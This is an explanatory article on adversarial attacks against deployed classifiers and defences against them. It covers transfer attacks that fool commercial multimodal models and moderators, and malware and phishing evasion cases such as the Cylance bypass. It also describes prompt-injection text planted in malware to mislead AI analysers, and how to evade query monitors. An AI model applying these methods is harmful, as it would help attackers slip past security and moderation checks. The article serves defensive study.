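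If the model returns a score, the attacker can estimate the slopes by experiment. They raise one feature slightly, send the new input and see whether the score goes up or down. This requires no knowledge of the model, but it can take many queries. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so testing them one at a time, at one query per second, would take about 42 hours for a single step. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many values at once and approximating the slopes, but they may still send enough nearly identical images for the provider to notice.

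Many products show only the final answer. A phisher who sends test messages to their own mailbox learns whether each one reached the inbox, but not how close it came to being blocked. The phisher usually learns nothing from making small changes to a blocked message, because it stays blocked.

The attacker can instead start with a heavily altered version of an image that the model already gets wrong, and blend it with the original. If the model still errs on an even mix, the attacker moves closer to the original, and if it doesn't, they move back. Ten such queries can locate the point where the answer changes to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then searches along the boundary between right and wrong answers for a point closer to the original. This needs even less information than a score-based attack, but generally more queries.

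A transfer attack may need no queries to the target model. The attacker obtains or trains another model for a similar task, uses its gradients to make an adversarial input, and sends that input to the target. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that adversarial inputs fill continuous regions instead of tiny isolated pockets, so a change in only roughly the right direction may still succeed.

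An attacker can also combine the two approaches by sending inputs to the target, recording its answers and training a substitute model to imitate them. The attacker can then use the substitute to make any number of adversarial inputs without querying the target again.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker lacks the target's parameters. They trained the target, an image classifier, to resist adversarial inputs, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

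| How they made the altered images | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No alteration | 87.3% |
| One step, using the target's own gradient | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, using the target's own gradient | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, using the target's own gradient | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, on a copy without the protective training | 86.0% |

The separately trained copy was a fairly good substitute for the target, but images made with the unprotected copy had almost no effect. Both copies had the same design as the target, so knowing the design wasn't enough. The attacker also needed a model that had learned to rely on similar features.

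### Can altered images fool commercial models?

Companies don't publish the parameters of their leading models, but attackers may still find good substitutes for the image encoder. This part turns a picture into a list of numbers that represent its content, which the model then uses to answer questions about the picture. CLIP, a family of encoders that anyone can download, learned from photographs and their captions. Commercial encoders may well have learned similar features from similar material.

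Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three CLIP encoders in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target picture, then altered the photograph in 300 small steps so that the encoders' numbers for it became more like those for the target and its captions. They made the images without querying the commercial models. Each image took about four minutes on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

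They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target picture. Another AI model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. With a limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading models, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. In one example, most models described an altered photo of a butterfly as a person asleep in bed with cats.

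Tighter limits reduced the average success rate on six of the models, from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested newer models in August 2026. They used a different method with five substitute models, and brightened, darkened and tinted the images during the search so that the changes would depend less on any one encoder. This table compares their success rates with those of MPCAttack, an earlier method, using the same 1,000 pairs of images and a limit of 16/255:

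| Model | MPCAttack | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

OpenAI's models seem to be getting harder to fool this way. MPCAttack succeeded 45.3% of the time on the older GPT-5.5, well above its rates on the three versions of GPT-5.6. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred inputs better than small GPT-4.1 models, though on a different task. But the new method recovered most of the drop in success rate, and it succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5. So an old attack's failure on a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

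### What counts as success

These rates can include attacks that only partly control the model's output. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, and many models described ducks or geese beside a colourful dock or boat. The fire engine's colours and shape still affected the description. A description rated just above 0.5 can be such a mixture.

The average rating across the ten models was 0.65, so a much stricter standard would lower the success rates. An attacker can often change the main subject of a description but may not get all the details they want.

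For some purposes, an attacker only needs the model to misidentify what a picture shows. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a moderator, for example, doesn't care which harmless scene the model describes instead. Nie and colleagues asked two models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. Altering the pictures cut the share that GPT-5.5 recognised as unsafe from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7% to 1.0%. The test used general-purpose models, and a company's moderation system may include other checks.

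Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help. In a smaller test by Nie and colleagues, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning. The error probably occurs in the image encoder, so the model starts reasoning from an incorrect representation of the picture.

The researchers sent the altered files directly to the models. An attacker who can upload a file, such as a profile picture, is in a similar position. An attacker who has to print the picture and rely on someone else's camera has a harder task, because the camera changes the colour values again. The alterations may also be more visible than the researchers suggest. One model described an altered picture as a "distorted, glitched image".

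### When the input still has to work

Slightly changing every byte almost always breaks a program, but not a picture. A byte in a program can be part of an instruction, and increasing it by one may turn that into a different instruction. The slopes are also harder to use, because following them might mean raising a byte by 0.3, and bytes can only hold whole numbers.

Many malware detectors judge a file by features calculated from it, such as its size or the Windows functions it uses, instead of its raw bytes. An attacker can work out which features would best fool the detector, but they still have to send a file, and there may be no working file with those features. Changing one feature can also change another. For example, adding text to a program makes the file larger.

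For files, web pages and emails, the attacker therefore looks for a sequence of permitted edits *t* that satisfies two conditions:

*f(t(x)) = "legitimate", and t(x) still does the attacker's job*

The general approach of Mądry and colleagues still applies to malware, because it starts by defining the set of changes an attacker can make. They limited the size of changes to images, but size may hardly matter for malware, since victims rarely look inside a program's file. An attacker can't alter an essential instruction, but may be able to add a million bytes that the program never uses.

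An invented linear detector shows how this works. It starts from −2.5 and adds a weight for each feature it finds:

| What the detector finds in the file | Weight | Can a ransomware author change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code for encrypting files | +3.0 | No, the attack depends on it |
| Code for deleting backups | +1.5 | Yes, but victims could then restore their files |
| A passage of text typical of office software | −0.5 each | Yes, by adding more |

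Ransomware with both kinds of code and no office text scores 2.0, which the logistic function turns into an 88% probability of malware. Removing the encryption code would lower the score most, but the ransomware could then no longer encrypt files. Adding five passages of office text lowers the score to −0.5, or a 38% probability, and the ransomware still works. Features that an attacker can add without impairing the malware are therefore weak evidence that a file is safe.

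A phishing page that imitates a bank's login page has to fool both the classifier and the victim, and its form must still send the password to the attacker. If the classifier uses only the page's code, the attacker can change a lot of it, because very different code can produce the same page on screen. If the classifier uses a screenshot, any change that affects it also appears on the victim's screen. But victims don't compare the page with the original pixel by pixel, so a slightly blurred logo may still fool them.

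Emails allow fewer tiny changes, since there is nothing halfway between "invoice" and "bill". An attacker with access to a filter's gradient could find which words raise the score most, but would still have to try replacements one by one. Each replacement also has to make sense in its sentence.

The search is mostly trial and error. The attacker makes a permitted edit, checks that the result still works, and keeps the edit if the score falls. Checking can be slow because it may require running the program on an isolated computer. If each check takes a minute, testing 1,000 versions takes about 17 hours on one machine, though an attacker can use several machines at once.

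Language models make it easy to produce versions to test, as Hortea and colleagues found. But variety alone resembles the random changes in the linear example, since some versions will look more suspicious to a detector and others less. To make steady progress, the attacker needs feedback from the target or from a good substitute for it. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 got a simple form of feedback by testing its malware against security products.

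## Which deployed classifiers have attackers fooled?

Researchers have fooled malware detectors, email filters and face recognition systems that companies had deployed. Criminals have fooled some too, in the known cases by using fake documents, generated video or blurred logos. There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using gradients or other mathematical methods that researchers study, though such a case would be hard to recognise.

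| Who did it, and how | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| Researchers or hired testers, by any method | At least seven products or services |
| Criminals, with simple tricks | Two frauds against identity checks, and 100 phishing pages that confused one detector |
| Criminals, with gradients or similar methods | None confirmed |

The first two counts are minimums, because a company that discovers such an attack can usually keep it secret. Most of the cases come from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 33 case studies in September 2025. The training organisation EC-Council has since counted 57, which it calls "real-world", but many were tests and many did not involve fooling a classifier. An early version of the catalogue, copied on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, has 11 cases. Researchers or company testers got past a classifier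 in five of them, and criminals did in one.

A case may be labelled an incident even if the attack fooled no model. PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, a copy of an ATLAS record, has that label, although the malware's prompt injection failed on every model the investigators tried.

### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber took the product apart to study how its model scored programs. The model relied heavily on text inside a program's file, and it strongly favoured files that resembled a particular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on an approved list, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

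The researchers copied text from the game and added it to the end of malicious files, without changing the malware's code. According to Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, this worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even a 50% success rate is bad for a detector, because the attack took so little effort.

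Like the invented detector that counted office text as a sign of safety, Cylance's model rated files as safer if they contained something that any attacker could add. Attackers needed no skill to use this weakness, although finding it had taken some.

Skylight published its findings on July 18, 2019 without warning Cylance first. Loeb (2019) questioned that decision in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal", but it had released an update by July 21. The update added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the game-text bypass, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar attacks.

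### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical part of an email that most people never see. If a customer had not set up the filter properly, an outsider could get those headers back in a bounce message. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected scores this way, trained a copycat model on them, and used it to learn how to write emails that the live filter would score more favourably, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*.

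This is the closest of these cases to a black-box attack with a substitute model. It is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in MITRE's public list of software flaws, with a low severity rating of 3.7 out of 10.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the copied score was only an interim figure in one spam engine, and that the product didn't use it directly to block mail. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from a batch of old scores would not match it. The company advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and said they could also remove the scores from headers.

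This is a reasonable defence, since a better interim score doesn't guarantee delivery. But according to the ATLAS record, the live system didn't detect the researchers' emails, and Proofpoint conceded that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected. Proofpoint didn't say in its response how many customers still relied on the old engine alone.

### Identity checks

Criminals have made money by getting past automated identity checks. In one ATLAS case, they used an app that replaces a phone's camera feed to show a face recognition service a generated video of the victim. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* reports that this got them into a tax system under the victim's name, where they issued invoices to supposed clients.

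Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million, according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*. He had fake driving licences made with other people's details and photos of himself, and needed no generated video. If the system compared his face with the photo on the licence, it may well have been right that they matched, but it failed by accepting a fake licence.

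Testers at iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, have since repeated the camera trick with newer tools. MITRE published the case in December 2025. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the testers used face-swapping software to pass mobile identity checks in a test environment. They also got past the "liveness" check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. iProov has an interest in making rival checks look weak, but the tax fraud shows that criminals were already using much the same method. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that criminals increasingly combine it with stolen or AI-generated identity documents.

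### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals rarely need the methods common in research papers. Its best evidence comes from a security company's phishing-page detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages.

In July 2022, this detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of those until they had 100 that might have been attempts to deceive the classifiers. They then worked out what had caused the trouble on each page. These were the most common tricks, and some pages used more than one:

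| What the phishers had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of them requires knowledge of the model.

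Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the attackers made any of these pages. More importantly, they looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. A gradient attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, and such a page would never have reached the company's analysts. So although the sample is good evidence that simple tricks are common, it is only weak evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

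The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This search has a similar limitation, since it finds only attacks that somebody noticed and described in those words.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not calculating an adversarial input. He also asked why Sophos should prioritize this threat when so many ordinary attacks already got past detection. This economic argument doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed adversarial attacks.

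A 2021 competition gives some idea of the work involved. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. Each time they submitted a page, they learned its score, which a real phisher usually wouldn't. Four teams beat every detector with every page:

| Place | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
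| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not reported |

The second-placed team used 343 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by querying them many times. But the rules rewarded teams for using few queries, so they edited the pages' code by hand instead. They also waited to see how their rivals did, so their 42 days overstates the time they needed. Still, the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished a month earlier. A criminal would probably prefer that result, or the fourth team's, which seems to have been mostly automated.

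Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% reported tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

A real content moderation system can be very different from the single classifier in a typical experiment. At Facebook, a spammer who posts a banned picture has to get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before an image classifier matters much. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time, so it is hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

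### Why small changes suit few attackers

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after using full access to AI systems with millions of users to try to break them. They argue that most attackers can't make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and that those who can have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes.

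Someone standing in front of a face recognition camera, for example, can't choose the colour value of each pixel. An attacker who replaces the camera feed can, but could simply show a different face instead, as the tax fraudsters did. The researchers also found that physical objects designed to fool a video system worked in only some frames.

Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with access to the models' parameters and all the software. Many of the weaknesses they discovered were in the code that combined the answers of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

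Their argument is less convincing for someone who uploads a banned picture. This attacker does control every pixel, and the picture has to stay recognisable or nobody will want to look at it. In tests by Nie and colleagues, altering unsafe pictures made leading models miss most of them. But the alterations still don't need to be invisible, because viewers who want the picture will put up with some visible noise.

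Costs have also fallen since these two papers appeared. The attack by Nie and colleagues needs only a consumer graphics card, and coding agents can now do much of the engineering that Berlin considered expensive. Criminals had little reason to use gradients in 2022, but that is only modest evidence about what they will do now.

### Malware that addresses its inspector

Malware authors have found a way to attack AI models without any mathematics. Security companies increasingly give language models the text from a suspicious file and ask what the file does, so attackers can try prompt injection by putting instructions for the model in the file.

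Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program called Skynet that someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained instructions meant to make an AI model label the file as clean. The researchers tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the instructions failed on both. The program was half-finished, so it may have been an experiment.

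The technique predates Skynet. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces it to FRUITSHELL, a simple backdoor from January 2025 that included a note telling AI models it was harmless. The same note later appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Copying a note takes almost no effort, so its spread doesn't show that it worked.

By July 2026, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos had collected 84 samples from four malware families designed to influence AI analysis. In the team's tests, the best techniques pushed the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. That rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker, because adding a few sentences to a file takes almost no effort. But the text has to be readable for the model to see it, so a scanner can search for it too.

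Government-backed groups have also tried to disrupt AI malware analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that it links to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake error messages, apparently meant to make an AI model respond as if its analysis session had failed. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a Russia-aligned group put a request that AI models normally refuse into a script used against a target in Ukraine, hoping the model would stop processing the script before it reached the malicious code.

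Both reports establish what the attackers intended, but neither identifies a security product that they fooled. The effect of a refusal also depends on what the product does next. If it lets the unchecked file through, the attack succeeds, but if it sends the file to a human analyst, the trick only draws attention to the malware. ESET's head of AI says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that AI analysis needs other kinds of detection behind it.

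In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found scripts filled with messages to its AI auditor. It tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts with similar messages added (*Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors*, 2026). One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while others barely changed. Very large numbers of messages often made a model more likely to flag a script. Burying the malicious code in a lot of harmless code worked better than any message.

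### When the malware tells a story

Models have become good at ignoring blunt orders, but they may still believe a plausible lie. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added misleading background information to malicious programs and asked three language models to judge them. The alteration was designed to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. This table shows the verdicts after the alteration:

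| Model | Windows: judged benign | Windows: not judged malicious | Linux: judged benign | Linux: not judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The "not judged malicious" columns include programs that a model labeled benign, suspicious or unknown. A file labeled suspicious may wait longer for an analyst than one labeled malicious, so a downgrade can help the attacker even if the model never labels the file benign.

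Gemini's result is striking because direct orders to the same model changed none of the 35 verdicts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is much older than the other two models, so the gap may be due more to age than to any lasting difference between the companies. Gemini had also originally judged all 35 Windows programs malicious, while GPT and Claude may have judged some of them only suspicious. If so, the attack changed fewer verdicts than the table shows.

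The lie worked much less well on the Linux programs, probably because it didn't fit what they did. Choi and colleagues also tried instructing Gemini not to trust claims inside a file. With that instruction, it classified 15 Windows programs as benign, down from 29 in a repeat of the original test.

The researchers built the analysis system that ran the language models in this study, but they also tested the altered Windows programs on Microsoft's Defender antivirus, which millions of people use. Defender had detected 39 of the 50 original programs, and it missed 10 of those 39 after the alteration. It doesn't interpret the story as a language model would, so the added material probably just disrupted the patterns it looks for.

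## What protects a deployed classifier?

No known method makes a classifier immune to adversarial inputs. Developers can make a model harder to fool, mainly by training it on adversarial inputs, but the model then makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Companies can also make attacks harder to develop, for example by hiding the model's scores and watching for suspicious queries. These measures are cheaper and probably the better investment for most companies, but makers of malware and fraud detectors have good reason to do both.

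### Training on adversarial inputs

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as:

*minimise over θ the average of: maximum over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y)*

As before, *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *L* for the loss. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as raising or lowering each colour value by up to 8. The attacker maximises the loss by finding the allowed change *d* that makes the model most wrong. The developer looks for parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged across all inputs.

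For each batch of images, the training software uses projected gradient descent to search for changes that increase the model's error, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered images. It makes new alterations for every batch because old ones become less effective as the model changes.

If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. Real models don't get close to this, and the search may miss the worst change. The training also covers only the changes in *S*, so a model that has learned to resist tiny changes to each pixel has no particular protection against a cropped or blurred logo.

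### What it costs

The leaderboard RobustBench compares models that developers have trained to resist attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the ordinary accuracy of its 186 defended models with that of undefended ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The middle columns describe the most robust model on each test:

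| Test | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the average for all the defended models that Bunzel matched to an undefended model of exactly the same design. The average includes early models, so a company starting now would probably lose less.

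Defenses greatly reduce errors on attacked images. An undefended model that was 94.8% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images got every attacked image wrong. But even the best defended model misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images, on a task as simple as telling cats from trucks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unpublished or more recent models may do better.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained one small network with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 51.6% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered inputs from 93.1% to 82.6%. Such losses occur partly because ordinary models rely on many weak clues that are usually right but easy to manipulate, and a robust model (one that is hard to fool) has to do without them.

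Adversarial training also needs much more computing than ordinary training. If the search for harmful changes takes seven steps, each update to the model requires about eight gradient calculations instead of one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) puts the total at 100 to more than 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training. A seven-step search alone can't explain a figure that high, but Mądry and colleagues found that robust models also have to be considerably larger, which adds to the computing needed.

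More computing helps protect a classifier, but it improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to the same paper.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The estimate assumes 2024 methods, so a better method could make it obsolete. People scored only about 90% because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer clearly showed what their labels said, which makes a perfect score the wrong target.

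### A guarantee from random noise

Testing an adversarially trained model can show that particular attacks failed, but not that every attack will. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for a limited kind of change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a system that works like this:

1. It makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each.
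2. A classifier that has learned from noisy images labels every copy.
3. The system returns the most common label.

A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winning label stays the same for any change shorter than:

*R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

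Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning label's share of the vote is *p₁*, and the runner-up's is *p₂*. *Φ⁻¹* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *Φ⁻¹*(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value.

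Suppose the noise is 0.5, and 90% of the copies come out as "stop sign" and 10% as "yield sign". The radius *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could reduce the stop sign's share to 75% at worst, so the answer would still be "stop sign". Only a change of at least 0.64 could bring its share down to 50%.

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 to one colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or a change of 16 to each of 100 values. But if an attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1, the total change has a length of about 1.5, well outside the radius, even though nobody would see it. The system might still classify that image correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

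The guarantee also lowers ordinary accuracy. With a noise level of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system had an ordinary accuracy of 67% on ImageNet and classified 49% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Doubling the noise allowed larger radii but cut ordinary accuracy to 57%. By 2023, other researchers had raised the share classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 from 49% to 71%.

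Calculating the radius took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Because the shares came from a random sample, each guarantee had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying an image without calculating a radius took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of images.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Numerical distance is a poor measure of how much a program or web page has changed. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. A guarantee about small changes to an image's colour values therefore does not cover an altered file or a phishing page with rewritten code.

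In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) adapted smoothing to files by deleting random bytes instead of adding noise. Their malware detector classified 91% of test files correctly with a guarantee that inserting, deleting or replacing up to 128 bytes would not change the result.

With a simple majority vote, the formula requires deletion to remove all the attacker's edits from more than half of the copies. For 128 single-byte edits, the system must delete more than 99% of each file. Remarkably, a classifier can still judge what is left. But 128 bytes is only a sentence or two of plain text, and malware authors can add as much text as they like, so this guarantee would have done little to stop someone pasting in long passages from a video game.

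*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) instead applies smoothing to 2,381 features calculated from each file. The guarantee holds only for limited changes to those features, but a single edit to a file can change many of them at once. This makes it hard to tell which edits to the file the guarantee covers.

A guarantee also ensures only that the answer will stay the same. If a detector wrongly classifies a malicious file as safe, the guarantee may just mean that small edits won't correct the mistake.

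### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it with a weak attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at one conference as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They designed attacks for each defence, known as adaptive attacks, and got past six completely and one partly.

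Those seven defences had mostly made the gradient useless without making the model much more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the measured gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial inputs still exist, but the attack can't find them.

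An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by letting the defence round the image as usual but calculating the slopes as if it hadn't. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker can average the slopes over many random alterations. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 9% or less for six defences and to 55% for a seventh. The other two defences they tested were forms of adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with its developers' claims.

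Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test was too weak. A single-step attack shouldn't beat one that takes many steps, and an attacker without the model's parameters shouldn't beat one who has them. An attack with no limit on changes is faulty if it ever fails, because the attacker can replace the whole picture.

Defences kept failing after these warnings, and researchers soon broke another thirteen. But testing has become more consistent, and many researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that testers don't need to tune. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, accuracy was often over 10 percentage points lower than in the original papers. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

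Developers can learn to beat a standard test such as AutoAttack without making a model much safer. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular model, though it notes that such work takes a lot of time and can't be standardised. A good AutoAttack score is not enough reason for a company to stop testing. Malware detectors need different tests, because AutoAttack changes pixels and doesn't produce working programs.

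### Making attacks harder to develop

Eykholt and colleagues argue that this style of testing has made researchers focus too much on the model. It assumes that an attacker can query the model freely, but a company can watch for suspicious users and block them. Because an attacker usually needs many attempts to make an adversarial input, the company may be able to stop the attacker before one works.

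Hiding a classifier's scores is an easy first step. It removes the detailed feedback that helped researchers copy Proofpoint's filter, but it doesn't prevent all copying. Kaspersky researchers trained a copy of their company's malware detector using only its yes-or-no answers, then used the copy to fool the original.

A company can also look for users who send many nearly identical inputs. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and flagged any new one that closely resembled them. It caught 87 of 100 black-box attacks on an image classifier before they succeeded. When the attacker sent 15 unrelated images between rounds of the attack, it still caught 81. But an attacker who sent enough unrelated images to push the earlier attack queries out of the monitor's memory succeeded almost every time.

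Such an attacker has to send many more queries, which takes time and may cost money. They can spread the queries over several accounts, so the monitor has to compare queries from all users and may raise more false alarms. Requiring a payment card or a verified identity makes extra accounts harder to get. None of this helps against an attacker who buys an antivirus product and tests malware on an offline computer.

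Regular retraining can make an attack obsolete before attackers recover what they spent developing it. Raff and colleagues suggest that even retraining every three months helps. But the old attack may still work on the retrained model, just as attacks often transfer between similar models. Developers can reduce this risk by adding recent attacks to the training data or removing the feature that the attackers exploited, as Cylance did.

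Human reviewers should check a random sample of all decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend, not only the cases the model is unsure about. If reviewers check 3,000 random delivered messages and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of delivered mail. If it delivers a million messages a day, up to about 1,000 of them could still be attacks. This estimate holds only if reviewers recognise the attacks they see.

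Sometimes the best solution doesn't involve the model. For the tax fraud that used generated video, Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. A more robust face recognition model might not have helped, because the video did show the victim's face.

### How much does a second check help?

Suppose a company receives 1,000 phishing emails. One check misses 20% of them and another misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 200 emails that got past the first, so 20 emails, or 2%, get through.

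But if the 100 emails that the second check misses are all among the 200 that the first one misses, then 100 emails, or 10%, get through. The second check works as well as before, but the first one adds nothing. In general:

*share that gets through = share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses*

Two text classifiers trained on similar emails will probably miss many of the same phishing emails. A text classifier and a check of the sender's domain are more likely to fail on different emails, but an attacker will look for an email that gets past both. A company therefore can't assume that errors will stay independent under attack, and should test the checks together, with attacks designed to beat the combination.

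A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail and either can block a message, together they may block almost 1% of it. This matters a lot when most mail is legitimate.

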